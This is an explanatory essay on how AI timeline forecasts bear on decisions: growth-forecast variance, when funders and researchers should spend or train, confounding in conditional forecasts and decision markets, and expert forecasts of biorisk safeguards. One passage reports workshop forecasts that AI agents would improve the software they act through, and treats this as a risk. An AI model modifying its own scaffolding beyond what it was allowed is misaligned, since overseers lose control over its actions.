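Economists' median forecasts for average annual US growth over 2025–2029 were 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty within each scenario. In the rapid scenario, for example, the median economist thought there was a 10% chance of growth below 1.2% and a 10% chance above 5.5%.

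To compare the two kinds of uncertainty, the researchers combined the economists' probability distributions into one, treating the slow and moderate scenarios as a single scenario. They then split the variance of the combined distribution into the average variance within a scenario and the variance between the scenarios' average growth rates. Each part can reflect an economist's own uncertainty or disagreement among economists.

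| Share of variance in 2030 growth forecasts | Own uncertainty | Disagreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within scenarios | 78.7% | 16.1% | 94.9% |
| Between scenarios | 4.9% | 0.3% | 5.1% |

(Rounding explains the small discrepancies in the totals.)

A rough calculation shows why the second row is small. The variance between two scenarios is *q*(1 − *q*)*d*², where *q* is the probability of rapid progress and *d* is the difference in expected growth. Here *q* is 0.14 and *d* is about 0.97 percentage points, so the variance between the scenarios is about 0.11. The total variance is 2.23, so the share is about 5%.

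If the economists knew for certain whether progress would be rapid, the standard deviation of their growth forecast would fall only from 1.49 percentage points to about 1.46. A finance ministry that wants a better growth forecast for the next few years should probably spend its research money on how quickly firms adopt AI and how adoption affects output. The 16.1% and 0.3% in the table suggest that economists also disagree mainly about those effects, and much less about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues cite a separate expert panel from February 2026 that thought rapid progress more likely but made similar economic forecasts.

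Timelines could still matter for policies aimed at unlikely outcomes. In the rapid scenario, the economists' combined forecast gives roughly a one in seven chance that fewer than 45% of American adults will be in the labour force by 2050, compared with about 62% now. A government that would then need a different welfare system has reason to find out whether rapid progress is coming, even if the answer barely improves its growth forecast.

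The 5% figure also depends on how the researchers defined the scenarios. Combining slow and moderate progress hides the difference between them. If I apply the same rough calculation to the median forecasts for all three scenarios, the share rises to 8–9%. The rapid scenario also has no upper limit, so one economist might imagine AI that barely qualifies and another something far more capable. The decomposition counts any resulting difference in their growth forecasts as disagreement about economics, although it is about AI. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this problem but think its effect was limited, because the economists' written explanations suggested that they understood the scenarios broadly similarly.

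The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the growth figure covers 2025–2029, so the most capable systems might arrive too late to affect it. The share for growth in 2045–2049 is also only 5.3%, but those forecasts still depend on what AI can do in 2030, so they don't show how much it would help to know whether such systems will arrive in 2035 or 2045.

The decomposition reflects these economists' beliefs, and someone with different beliefs about growth would get a different answer. If a person gave rapid progress the same 14% probability but expected it to add ten percentage points to annual growth, the difference between scenarios would account for about 85% of the variance, assuming the same uncertainty within each scenario. For that person, research on timelines would be one of the best ways to improve a growth forecast.

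## How timelines change when to spend and train

A foundation that has settled on a cause still has to decide how fast to spend its money. If it spends now, the research it funds may be finished before advanced AI arrives. If it invests the money, it can pay for more research later, provided advanced AI hasn't arrived by then. Researchers face a similar choice, because taking a degree or training recruits means doing less research now in the hope of doing more later. AI companies also face it when they order computing capacity years in advance.

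### What a year's delay gains and loses

Suppose a fund earns 8% a year after inflation, and a dollar buys the same amount of research whenever the fund spends it. In a year, a dollar grows to $1.08, but it can no longer buy useful research if AGI arrives first. Waiting a year is therefore better than spending now only if the chance of AGI in that year is below 1 − 1/1.08, or about 7.4%. Funders may also apply a discount rate, for example to allow for the chance that a war or pandemic makes the research pointless. A discount rate of 2% a year lowers the limit to about 5.5%.

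A median date alone doesn't settle this choice either. Someone who gives AGI a 5% chance in each of the next ten years should wait at first. After two years without AGI, their chance for the third year rises to 5.6% (5% out of the remaining 90%), which is high enough that they should spend. Someone with the same median who expects no AGI for eight years should keep the money invested for most of that time.

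In this example the fund goes straight from spending nothing to spending everything. A real fund that tried this would run out of good researchers to hire. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) assumes that doubling a year's research spending speeds up research by only 23%. Under that assumption, spending $20 million in one year buys 1.23 times as much research as spending $10 million, while spending $10 million in each of two years buys twice as much. Ignoring interest, spreading the money over both years is better unless the chance of AGI arriving before the second year is above 77%.

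### How fast a fund should spend

*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* presents an early toy model in which donors decide once a decade how much to spend on safety research. If the median AGI date is 2050, their best spending rate peaks at 3% of capital a year. If the median is ten years away, the best rate is 5% a year for the first decade, and if it is a century away, they should spend nothing for 50 years.

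Cook and Corlouer built a more detailed model, in which a single funder controls all the money for AI safety and divides it between research and influence over AI developers. With research alone, a simple version is

d*M*/d*t* = *rM* − *x*,

d*R*/d*t* = *x*^0.3,

*U* = ∫ *p*(*t*) *Q*(*R*(*t*)) e^(−*δt*) d*t*.

The fund *M* grows at the rate of return *r* and shrinks by the spending *x*, which adds to the stock of research *R*. *Q* is the probability that AGI goes well given *R*, *p*(*t*) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time *t*, and *δ* is the discount rate. The funder chooses spending over time to maximize *U*, the discounted probability of success. *Q* follows an S-shaped curve, so extra research raises it a little at first, then a lot, then a little again.

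For a problem of medium difficulty, the best average spending rate for 2022–2030 was about 30% of capital a year if the median AGI forecast was 2030, 12% if it was 2040 and 10% if it was 2050. Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were then spending at most 3%. For a harder problem, the best rate was higher if the median was 2030 but lower if it was later, probably because a funder with more time can save until it has enough money to reach the steep part of the curve.

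The two models give very different spending rates even for similar AGI dates. The toy model gives 5% a year for a median AGI date ten years away, while Cook and Corlouer's gives 25–35% for a median eight years away. They differ partly because the toy model treats money left over after AGI as valuable. An earlier draft of the toy model gave leftover money no value and led to much faster spending. Cook later guessed that capital would most likely be useless after superintelligence, which is a reason to give sooner. A funder's view of what money will buy after AGI can therefore affect the spending rate as much as the expected date does.

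The exact percentages deserve little trust. Cook and Corlouer's model has around 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook wrote that he had spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". The model also leaves out research by people outside the fund, an omission they considered its biggest weakness, especially for long timelines. To estimate how fast the money would grow, they counted $32.3 billion in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. More than half of that was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed weeks after they published.

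Cook and Corlouer assume steady growth in their main results, which leaves out the risk that savings disappear. They later added a version in which nearly every input was uncertain and investments could lose money. The best fixed spending rate in that version was 4–6% a year, far below the 30% figure but still above what they thought funders were spending.

### The cost of following the wrong timeline

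Cook then extended the model to find out how much a funder would gain from better timelines. He used two timeline models. The short one had a median AGI date of 2027, with a 25% chance by 2025 and a 75% chance by 2030. The medium one had a median of 2039, with a 25% chance by 2030 and a 75% chance by 2060. A funder with credence (degree of belief) *c* in the short model and 1 − *c* in the medium one mixes the two distributions in those proportions and finds the best spending schedule for the mixture.

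To estimate the value of a funder changing their mind, Cook assumed the new credence was correct and compared the best schedule for it with the one the funder would have followed under the old credence. The table shows his results for a funder who moves from certainty in one model to certainty in the other, assuming that making AGI go well is of medium difficulty. The scores are discounted probabilities of success.

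| Timeline model the funder now accepts | Score with the old schedule | Score with the new schedule | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short (had believed medium) | 0.178 | 0.213 | 20% |
| Medium (had believed short) | 0.127 | 0.172 | 35% |

The larger gain goes to the funder who wrongly expected AGI soon, since it would have spent money early that could have grown for years. Cook's summary reverses this, giving a 40% gain for moving to short timelines and 20% for moving to medium ones. The table's figures are probably right, because he also writes later that people who are very confident in short timelines have the most to gain.

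Few funders are certain of either model, and an undecided one has less to gain. Suppose a funder gives each model a 50% chance. If it followed the medium schedule regardless, it could expect 0.175, the average of 0.178 and 0.172. If it knew which model was right, it could expect about 0.193, the average of 0.213 and 0.172. Knowing would therefore raise its expected result by at most 10%, and by less if a compromise between the two schedules beats the medium one.

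The funder gained almost nothing from changing its credence by less than ten percentage points, and very little even from moving from 40% to 60%. This is to be expected when spending can change gradually, because a small change in credence shifts the best spending rate only a little, and rates close to the best one do nearly as well. If the loss grew with the square of the error in credence, the loss from a ten-point error would be a hundredth of the loss from a hundred-point error.

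Both timeline models date from 2022, and the other inputs are again Cook's guesses. A funder today would need to rerun the calculation with current timelines.

### Whether to take a degree first

Cook and Corlouer also made a version of their model for skills, people and trust, which grow if a group invests in them. The group can "crunch", using up some of this capacity on work that helps immediately. It should crunch with 5–10% of its capacity each year at first if the median AGI date is 2030, and with at most about 3% if the median is 2040 or 2050. Correcting the wrong timeline was worth about a fifth when the true timeline was short and nearly half when it was medium. Mistakes about timelines may therefore do more harm in decisions about people than in decisions about money.

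*Timelines to what?* (Levin, 2026) gives the example of someone who could start an entry-level policy job in January 2027 or first take a two-year master's degree. The degree would make her 40% more effective in each year after she graduates until the end of 2036, and would make no difference after that. If she plans around a median forecast of transformative AI at the end of 2033, she can work seven years before then without the degree or five with it. Five years at 1.4 times the effect equal seven years without the degree, so the options tie.

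Trevor Levin thinks she should instead ask when people will make the most important decisions about AI, and how much she could affect them. He took the shares of importance in the table from a conversation with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. The weights represent how much one person can achieve in each period. Levin multiplied each share by its weight, giving 45, 25, 20 and 13.3, then divided each result by the total, 103.3.

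| Period | Share of importance | Weight | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

If she goes straight to work, she works for the whole period to 2036 and scores 44 + 24 + 19 = 87. If she takes the degree, she misses the years before 2029 and scores 1.4 × (24 + 19), or about 61 using unrounded figures, so she should take the job. With equal weights, the job scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 and the degree scores 1.4 × 45 = 63, so the degree is slightly better.

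Levin warned that his weights are quite possibly "totally wrong". He adapted them from answers to a somewhat different question in a 2024 survey inside Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder. But the job is still the better choice if the weight on the years before 2029 is lower than 3, as long as it is above 1.2. At a weight of 3, the degree would have to double her yearly effect to be worth taking.

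If the degree's benefit lasted beyond 2036, the break-even weight would rise to about 1.6. Some of the 15% may also belong to decisions people made before 2027, which she can no longer affect. The calculation assumes that she achieves nothing while studying, but she could write a thesis on a current policy problem or leave the course early. Levin is on a four-year leave from his own master's and doubts he will go back.

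The answer for one student also isn't a rule for everyone. If every student skipped the degree, there would be few trained people in the 2030s, so the next student to take it would be worth more. Levin did not call for a large shift, because he thought the field's current mix of short- and long-term work might already be close to what his weights imply.

### Planning for a wide range of dates

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that people should plan for both early and late arrival of transformative AI. He defines this as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median arrival date is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three years to a hundred.

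Ord's main reason is that well-informed experts disagree, and none can be confident of being right. He adds that individual experts give wide ranges. When Ord wrote in March 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance that AI matching top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would arrive in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next and 37% later. On those figures, someone who planned only for the next term, the likelier of the two, would have an almost two-thirds chance of being wrong. In its November forecast, the AI Futures Project expects AI of roughly this kind much sooner, but still gives at least a 35% chance that it arrives in 2028 or later.

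One of Ord's examples of slow work is a book, which takes about five years to have much effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 20%, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would have if AI were no concern. He thinks that if someone's best option would otherwise be a project that takes five to ten years to produce results, it is still the best about half the time. His other examples include doctorates, founding research fields and training students. In 2009, he and Will MacAskill started Giving What We Can, whose members donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined.

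Ord accepts that work now may count for more because few people are doing it, and that this can outweigh the risk of finishing late. If, using Levin's weight, the 20% of cases where AI comes within five years count three times as much as the rest, the book keeps only 0.8 / (0.6 + 0.8), or 57%, of its value. To be worth writing, it would have to achieve at least 1.75 times as much as work that has an immediate effect, compared with 1.25 times under equal weights. A book or a new research field might well achieve that much, but a routine qualification probably wouldn't.

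In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord recommended more effort over the following decade on self-improvement, growth and choosing the field's direction. That decade has passed, but he still sees room for slow projects. In July 2026 he told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that AGI could easily be more than ten years away. Delaney agrees in *What timelines to act on* that building career skills and growing the AI safety community are best suited to medium or long timelines.

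Ord wants governments and universities to prepare more for the early arrival of advanced AI. His worry about slow projects applies instead to specialists in AI risk, who may already be basing their plans on early dates.

### How much extra weight early arrival deserves

Levin drew his case for favouring short timelines from Greenblatt. If AI arrives soon, few people will have worked on the risks, so each person's contribution counts for more. An early arrival is also easier to prepare for, because the leading companies, technical methods and politicians will probably be much the same as today's. People preparing for a system that might appear in 2040 have to guess at all of these.

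The strongest reply is *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. The paper points out that longer timelines also give people time to build up money, staff and understanding. If the effective altruism community's resources keep growing by 10–25% a year, as they have in the past, they will be 2.4 to 7.5 times as large after nine years. Diminishing returns shrink this advantage. Under Cook and Corlouer's assumption about research, multiplying a year's spending by that much makes research only 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast. Forethought expects money to go further than that if funders can by then hire AI systems to do safety research.

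Forethought also argues that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well. Two of its researchers estimated the chance of a very good future if no takeover happens, allowing for dangers such as a small group seizing power. One put the value of the future 29% higher if AI research is fully automated by 2035 rather than by 2027, and the other put it 54% higher. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. The researchers stressed that these were guesses, and that on another day they might have ranked the short timeline highest.

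The reply weakens the case for focusing on short timelines, but not enough to change everyone's decision. If Levin's student divides her weight of 3 by 1.54, the higher of the two ratios, she gets about 1.9. That is above 1.2, so she should still take the job. Forethought likewise thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should probably focus on short timelines when they work on preventing a takeover. It advises funders to give more attention to dates near 2035, and tentatively suggests that people who want to improve the future in other ways focus on 2045.

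Funders and researchers can thus share a forecast and still act on different parts of it. Money that a funder doesn't spend this year will still be there next year, usually with interest. A researcher can't save a year of work, except by using it to build skills or train others. With little time left, skilled people are likely to be scarcer than money, and a large grant can't produce experienced staff within months. A funder that wants to be able to spend quickly in 2030 therefore has to pay for some training now, even if it keeps most of its money invested.

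## Forecasting what a policy would change

A foundation deciding how fast to spend needs to know when advanced AI is likely to arrive. A government considering a law on AI also needs to know what the law would change. It could ask forecasters how likely harm is if the law passes and if it doesn't, but comparing the two probabilities could give a misleading picture of the law's effect even if both are accurate.

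### A good law that looks harmful

Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI systems built in the next few years will be highly dangerous. Legislators will see warning signs before they vote, so they are more likely to pass a proposed safety law if the danger is high. The law would halve the probability of harm whether or not the danger is high.

| | High danger (30%) | Low danger (70%) |
|---|---|---|
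| Probability that the law passes | 80% | 20% |
| Probability of harm without the law | 10% | 1% |
| Probability of harm with the law | 5% | 0.5% |

There is a 24% chance that danger is high and the law passes, and a 14% chance that danger is low and the law passes. If the law passes, the probability that danger is high is therefore 24/38, or 63%, and the probability of harm is about 3.3%. If it fails, those probabilities are 6/62, or just under 10%, and about 1.9%. A minister who compared 3.3% with 1.9% would conclude that the law raises the risk of harm.

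But if the government imposed the law regardless of the danger, the probability of harm would be 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 0.5% = 1.85%. If it ruled the law out regardless of the danger, the probability would be 3.7%, so the law's causal effect is to halve the risk.

The two calculations differ only in how much weight they give to high danger. With *d* for the level of danger,

P(harm given that the law passes) = Σ over *d* of P(harm given the law and *d*) × P(*d* given that the law passes),

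P(harm if the government imposes the law) = Σ over *d* of P(harm given the law and *d*) × P(*d*).

Statisticians write the probability of harm if the law were imposed regardless of the level of danger as P(harm | do(law)). They call danger a confounder because it affects both whether the law passes and whether harm occurs.

Confounding can also make a policy look better than it is. Suppose that companies lobby hardest against a law when AI is powerful, so it passes 20% of the time if danger is high and 80% of the time if danger is low. Even if the law did nothing, the probability of harm would be 1.9% where it passed and 6.7% where it failed, so the law would seem to remove more than two-thirds of the risk.

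In 2022, a play-money market put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat that year at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and implied a 5.4% chance if it didn't. In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight suggested that the zone might lead to clashes between NATO and Russian aircraft, or that declaring it might reveal that NATO's leaders were aggressive and likely to take other risks. Dynomight thought the first explanation was probably right, but the prices were consistent with both.

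### Ways to ask about the effect

The simplest remedy is to ask about a policy imposed at random, for example: "Suppose a coin flip next January decides whether this law takes effect. How likely is harm if it does, and if it doesn't?" Forecasters who accepted the premise would answer 1.85% if the law takes effect and 3.7% if it doesn't. But nobody will flip the coin, so the question will never resolve and nobody can be paid for a good answer. Some forecasters will also find it hard to ignore what a law's passage usually signals. And a law that nobody voted for might work less well than one with political support, because companies would expect its repeal.

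A second remedy is to hold the background conditions fixed. The forecasters give separate answers for high and low danger, and the minister combines them using the 30% and 70% probabilities. Some of the answers can be scored later if the question defines danger by something measurable, such as whether any model has passed a certain test by the day of the vote. The method gives the right result as long as the forecasters hold fixed everything that affects both whether the law passes and how much harm occurs, and nothing that the law itself changes. If the law works by slowing AI development, for example, holding AI's abilities in 2030 fixed would hide the law's main benefit.

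Careful timing removes one source of error. If the question is about harm two years from now and the vote is next month, the harm can't have caused the vote. But a confounder can still affect both, as danger does in the example.

The third remedy is to make some decisions at random. Dynomight proposes that the decision-maker roll a 20-sided die after people have placed their bets. On any number from 1 to 19, everyone gets their money back and the decision-maker does whatever seems best, which may include following the market. On a 20, a coin flip determines the policy and the bets stand. Traders then have a reason to estimate the causal effect, because the result of the coin flip doesn't depend on the danger. A research funder with a hundred similar applications could do this without losing much, but few parliaments would choose a law on AI by coin flip. Traders also have little reason to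 do careful research for a bet with a 95% chance of a refund.

A close vote can sometimes substitute for random assignment. Dynomight credits the economist Robin Hanson with the idea of an election market in which bets count only if the result is nearly even. A similar market could cover a law that passes or fails by one vote, although a narrow win might also make the law easier to repeal.

### Government by conditional markets

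In *Futarchy*, Hanson proposes using conditional markets to choose policy. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and people would bet on what it would be with and without each proposed policy. If the bets clearly implied that a policy would raise welfare, it would become law. The organisers would cancel the bets that depended on the option not taken.

Hanson argues that betting rewards people who know something and drives out those who don't. He notes that betting markets have predicted US elections better than opinion polls, and Hewlett-Packard's printer sales better than the company's own forecasts. These are good reasons to trust markets as forecasters but weaker reasons to let them make decisions, because those markets didn't choose the president or set the company's sales policy.

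A 2015 post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, argued that if legislators used prediction markets to choose policies, the prices would not measure causal effects and could lead a society to the wrong decision. Dynomight's *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025) argued that promising to follow the market would not solve the problem, because even if the promise kept legislators' private information from affecting the choice, information that reaches traders later can confound the prices in the same way.

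Dynomight gives an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. People trade contracts on each coin that pay $1 if it lands heads. The organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price and refunds the bets on the other. Coin A is slightly more likely to land heads, but a trader should pay more for coin B, because she will win if other traders discover that it always lands heads and get her money back if they discover that it always lands tails and its price collapses.

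In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepted that prices would be wrong in this case, but said the problem arises only when new information appears after traders set prices and before someone makes the decision. When Bolton Bailey ran the coin example as a real market, coin B traded far above coin A until he revealed coin B's nature a day before the close. The prices were right by the close, when the decision was made.

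Dynomight's answer was a market in which nobody knows when the decision will come. Every day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes at once and a 1 in 30 chance that the organiser reveals whether coin B always lands heads. Half the time, the market closes first and the organiser flips coin B, assuming that it has the higher price. The other half of the time, the organiser flips B only if it always lands heads. The bets on B stand in 79.5% of cases and pay out in 59%, so before any reveal a contract is worth 59/79.5, or about 74 cents. If the market closes early, the organiser therefore flips the worse coin. B's chance of heads is only one percentage point lower than A's, but by the same arithmetic a trick coin with a 45% chance of heads would also have a higher price than coin A.

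Hanson's solution is to add an option to wait. Just before each possible decision, traders would bet on flipping A now, flipping B now or deciding later. Bets on flipping B now would stand only if the flip came before any more news, so they would be worth 59 cents. He also recommends announcing the time of the decision in advance and letting people with inside information trade. A company board could probably do all of this, but a government would find it harder because officials who have seen classified tests of an AI model may not be free to trade on that information.

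Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* adds that a government could randomly reject about 5% of the policies it would otherwise adopt, which should do less harm than adopting policies it doesn't want. A reader asked whether the bets would then have to be conditional on the random rejection itself, and in the example of the safety law they would. If the "no law" bets cover every way the law can fail to pass, the estimated probability of harm without it is 2.0%, still well below the 3.3% with it. If they cover only random rejections, the estimate is 6.7%, which correctly shows that the law halves the risk in the cases where legislators want it. But those bets would be called off more than 98% of the time.

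Traders can also profit by steering the decision. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a proof by Othman and Sandholm that, in some decision markets, a fully informed trader with no stake in the outcome can gain by causing a worse choice. Suppose a sponsor always adopts whichever of two safeguards has the higher forecast of success. It pays traders for reducing the squared error of the adopted safeguard's forecast. Safeguard A is correctly forecast at 80%. Safeguard B is forecast at 30%, but one trader knows the forecast should be 70%. If she corrects it, the sponsor adopts A and she earns nothing. If she raises it to 81%, the sponsor adopts B, even though it is worse, and she can expect a reward because 81% is much closer than 30% to the correct 70%.

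According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021), traders earn the most in expectation by forecasting honestly if the sponsor gives every option some chance of adoption and divides each reward by that chance. If B has a 5% chance, the reward for correcting its forecast is 20 times as large when the sponsor adopts it. The trader's expected reward, in units of squared error, is then 0.16 for telling the truth and 0.148 for exaggerating. To get honest forecasts, the sponsor must sometimes adopt the option it believes is worse.

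### Safeguards against biological risk

Most forecasts of what an AI policy would do come from surveys, which avoid the incentive problems of markets but still depend on well-chosen questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated how that probability would change under 13 scenarios for AI capabilities and under several policies.

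| Condition | Median expert's annual risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists at solving problems with laboratory experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with both safeguards | 0.4% |

One safeguard required the most advanced AI models to be proprietary, so that nobody could download and modify them, and protected against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety rules). The other was a law in the major economies requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. The forecasters estimated that the two safeguards together would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. They also estimated that the safeguards would bring the risk close to the baseline in a milder scenario, in which AI enabled 10% of non-experts to synthesise the virus.

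This design removes the most obvious confounder. The 1.25% and 0.4% figures assume the same AI capability, so experts had no reason to treat the safeguards as a sign that AI had become more dangerous. They could still have associated the safeguards with other differences. For example, an expert might have assumed that countries that had agreed to screen DNA orders also had better disease surveillance, and credited the safeguards with some of the benefits of that surveillance.

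Small differences between the figures probably mean little. It is odd that success on a laboratory troubleshooting test raises the risk to 1.5%, while actually enabling half of non-experts to make influenza raises it only to 1.25%. The estimated effect of the safeguards is more than three times as large as this 0.25-point gap, so it is less likely to be noise.

The forecasters were badly wrong about when one of the conditions would be met. Most thought that AI would not match the best virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030. In April 2025, the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found through testing that OpenAI's o3 model already did. The 0.3% baseline depended partly on that mistake. A forecaster whose estimate would rise to 1.5% if AI passed the test can't consistently give a baseline of 0.3% while believing that AI has more than a 20% chance of passing.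 A government that trusted these dates and planned to introduce safeguards when the capability arrived would have started at least five years late.

### The institute's later forecasts

A later survey is a rough check on whether people change their minds as much as they expect to. Parry and colleagues surveyed forecasters some months after the o3 result, but before those forecasters learned how the laboratory trial had turned out. Their median estimate of the risk of a slightly broader class of outbreaks in 2028 was 0.3%. If they had reacted to the o3 result as the first group had predicted, the median should have been near 1.5%. The second group included different people, who may have doubted from the start that the test mattered. But the comparison is still a reason to distrust the 1.5% figure, and perhaps also the estimates for the safeguards, which relied on the same kind of guess.

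In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts to forecast the cybercrime losses that Americans would report to the FBI. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median forecast for 2031 was $46 billion if AI progress was slow until 2030 and $70 billion if it was rapid. For 2026, the median forecasts were $25 billion and $31 billion. What AI can do in 2030 can't affect losses in 2026, so the 2026 forecasts differ because rapid progress by 2030 would suggest that AI was already improving quickly in 2026. This probably also explains some of the gap for 2031, so a policy that slowed AI from 2027 onwards might not reduce that year's losses by the full $24 billion.

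*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a separate pilot survey, asked cybersecurity experts and strong forecasters about programs that spread between machines on their own. Their median probability that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 roughly tripled when they assumed that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to write "elite exploits", which can take over widely used software without the user doing anything. But they disagreed about which safeguards and release policies would reduce the risk most. A company could conclude from this that it should test its models for the ability to write such exploits, but not which safeguards or release policy to adopt if a model has it.

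### Five or six answers to a question

The biological-risk study had 68 participants. A 2023 workshop run by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce the risks of AI, had about 20, and on average only five or six answered each question. Aldred (2023) reported the median answers in *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* and warned that they had "low to moderate resilience". With so few forecasters, a median can shift by several percentage points if one person changes their mind.

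Participants forecast whether AI agents would improve the software through which they act. They put the probability at 90% if there were no restrictions on models calling themselves through their own programming interfaces, and at 67% if there were. Aldred concluded that making these restrictions more likely could be a high-impact intervention for anyone worried about self-improving agents. The forecast chance of restrictions was 7%. If restrictions caused the entire 23-point gap, a campaign that raised their chance to 17% would cut the probability of self-improvement by 2.3 points.

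The workshop's other answers suggest that much of the gap may not be causal. Participants thought there was a 5% chance that the US would adopt both these restrictions and controls on releasing powerful models openly, and a 60% chance of self-improvement if it did. If one treats the medians as a single person's beliefs, the restrictions have a 7% chance of passing, including the 5% chance that both policies pass. The probability of self-improvement averages 67% across all cases where the restrictions pass, so it must be about 85% where they pass without the release controls. On these numbers, the restrictions alone lower the probability by only about five points, and a campaign for them would achieve far less than the 23-point gap suggests. The exact figure depends heavily on rounding, and the two sets of answers may have come from different people.

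In another answer, participants gave a 30% chance of US limits on computing power by 2025 if a moderate AI catastrophe came first, compared with 10% if it didn't. They therefore expected danger to make policy more likely, as in the example of the safety law. This would have the opposite effect, making a policy look less effective than it is.

### What can be tested

Once a government adopts a policy, nobody can observe what would have happened without it. If both biological safeguards are in place in 2028, and AI by then enables half of non-experts to make influenza, the 0.4% forecast can be scored, but the 1.25% forecast can't, because it assumes no safeguards. If AI can't help that many people by then, neither forecast can be scored. The safeguards' estimated effect is the difference between the two forecasts, so it can never be scored directly.

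Even the forecast that resolves would provide very little evidence about which figure is right, because an epidemic is unlikely under either. If the annual risk stayed constant, it would take about 270 years without an epidemic for the evidence to favour 0.4% over 1.25% by ten to one.

An event can also come close to meeting a forecast's condition without counting. The institute's panel gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. This didn't count because the models had already been released, so any forecast of what would follow from a restricted release would have remained unresolved.

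Partial tests are still possible. *Forecasting in Policymaking* (Spokojny, 2022) suggests breaking a proposed strategy into the steps that have to succeed and forecasting each one. For DNA screening, forecasters could predict how many companies will comply within a year and how many disguised test orders they will catch. If the companies miss most of the test orders, the estimate that safeguards would reduce the risk to 0.4% is too optimistic. Spokojny also notes that nobody has rigorously studied how well conditional forecasting works for choosing between policies.

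Forecasters' records on related questions help a little in deciding which forecasts to trust. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the 15 people who had best predicted the laboratory trial gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole group. Their record is a reason to lean towards the lower number, although predicting what novices will do in a laboratory is a different skill from predicting how a law will affect an epidemic.

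The best evidence about a policy's effect would come from many similar decisions, some of them made at random. A DNA supplier could introduce a new screening method at a randomly chosen half of its sites and compare how many test orders each half catches. It could then score forecasts of the difference against the measured causal effect. No such test exists for an international treaty on AI, because the treaty either takes effect or doesn't.

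## Acting when forecasts sharply disagree

Many decisions about AI must be made before anyone knows which forecast is right, and more data may not make forecasters agree. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. (Language models drafted most of this RAND report under the researchers' direction.) Decision-makers can average the forecasts and maximise expected value, divide the budget among several worldviews, choose the option with the smallest worst-case regret, or keep options open and revise the plan later.

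### Averaging the forecasts

Suppose a foundation should choose its fast programme over its slow one if the probability of short timelines is above 38.5%. One group of forecasters puts that probability at 90% and another puts it at 10%. If the foundation gives the first group 70% weight and the second 30%, the weighted average is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 10% = 66%, so it should choose the fast programme.

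If the foundation can run only one programme and cares only about the expected payoff, this average is all it needs. The weights don't have to be precise, because the fast programme is better as long as the foundation has at least 36% confidence in the group that expects AI early.

The foundation should average the forecasters' probabilities rather than their predicted dates. If one group is almost sure of 2030 and the other of 2050, the average date is 2040, which both groups consider unlikely. A programme timed for 2040 would probably be ten years early or late.

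### How returns decide the split

Now suppose the foundation can divide its budget. It has a credence of 0.7 in an "early" worldview and 0.3 in a "late" one. Each worldview has its own programme, which achieves nothing if the other worldview is right. If *x* is the share of the budget that goes to the early programme, and *f* gives the good a programme does with its share, the foundation should maximise

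0.7 *f*(*x*) + 0.3 *f*(1 − *x*).

If returns are linear, each dollar has an expected value of 0.7 in the early programme and 0.3 in the late one, so the early programme should get everything. If returns diminish, the foundation should split the money so that the last dollar in each programme does the same expected good, which happens when 0.7 *f*′(*x*) = 0.3 *f*′(1 − *x*). With square-root returns, the ratio of the early budget to the late one is (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4 to 1. With logarithmic returns, it is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3 to 1.

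| Returns | Good done with share *x* | Early programme | Late programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | *x* | 100% | 0% |
| Square-root | √*x* | 84% | 16% |
| Cook and Corlouer's assumption for research | *x*^0.3 | 77% | 23% |
| Logarithmic | log *x* | 70% | 30% |

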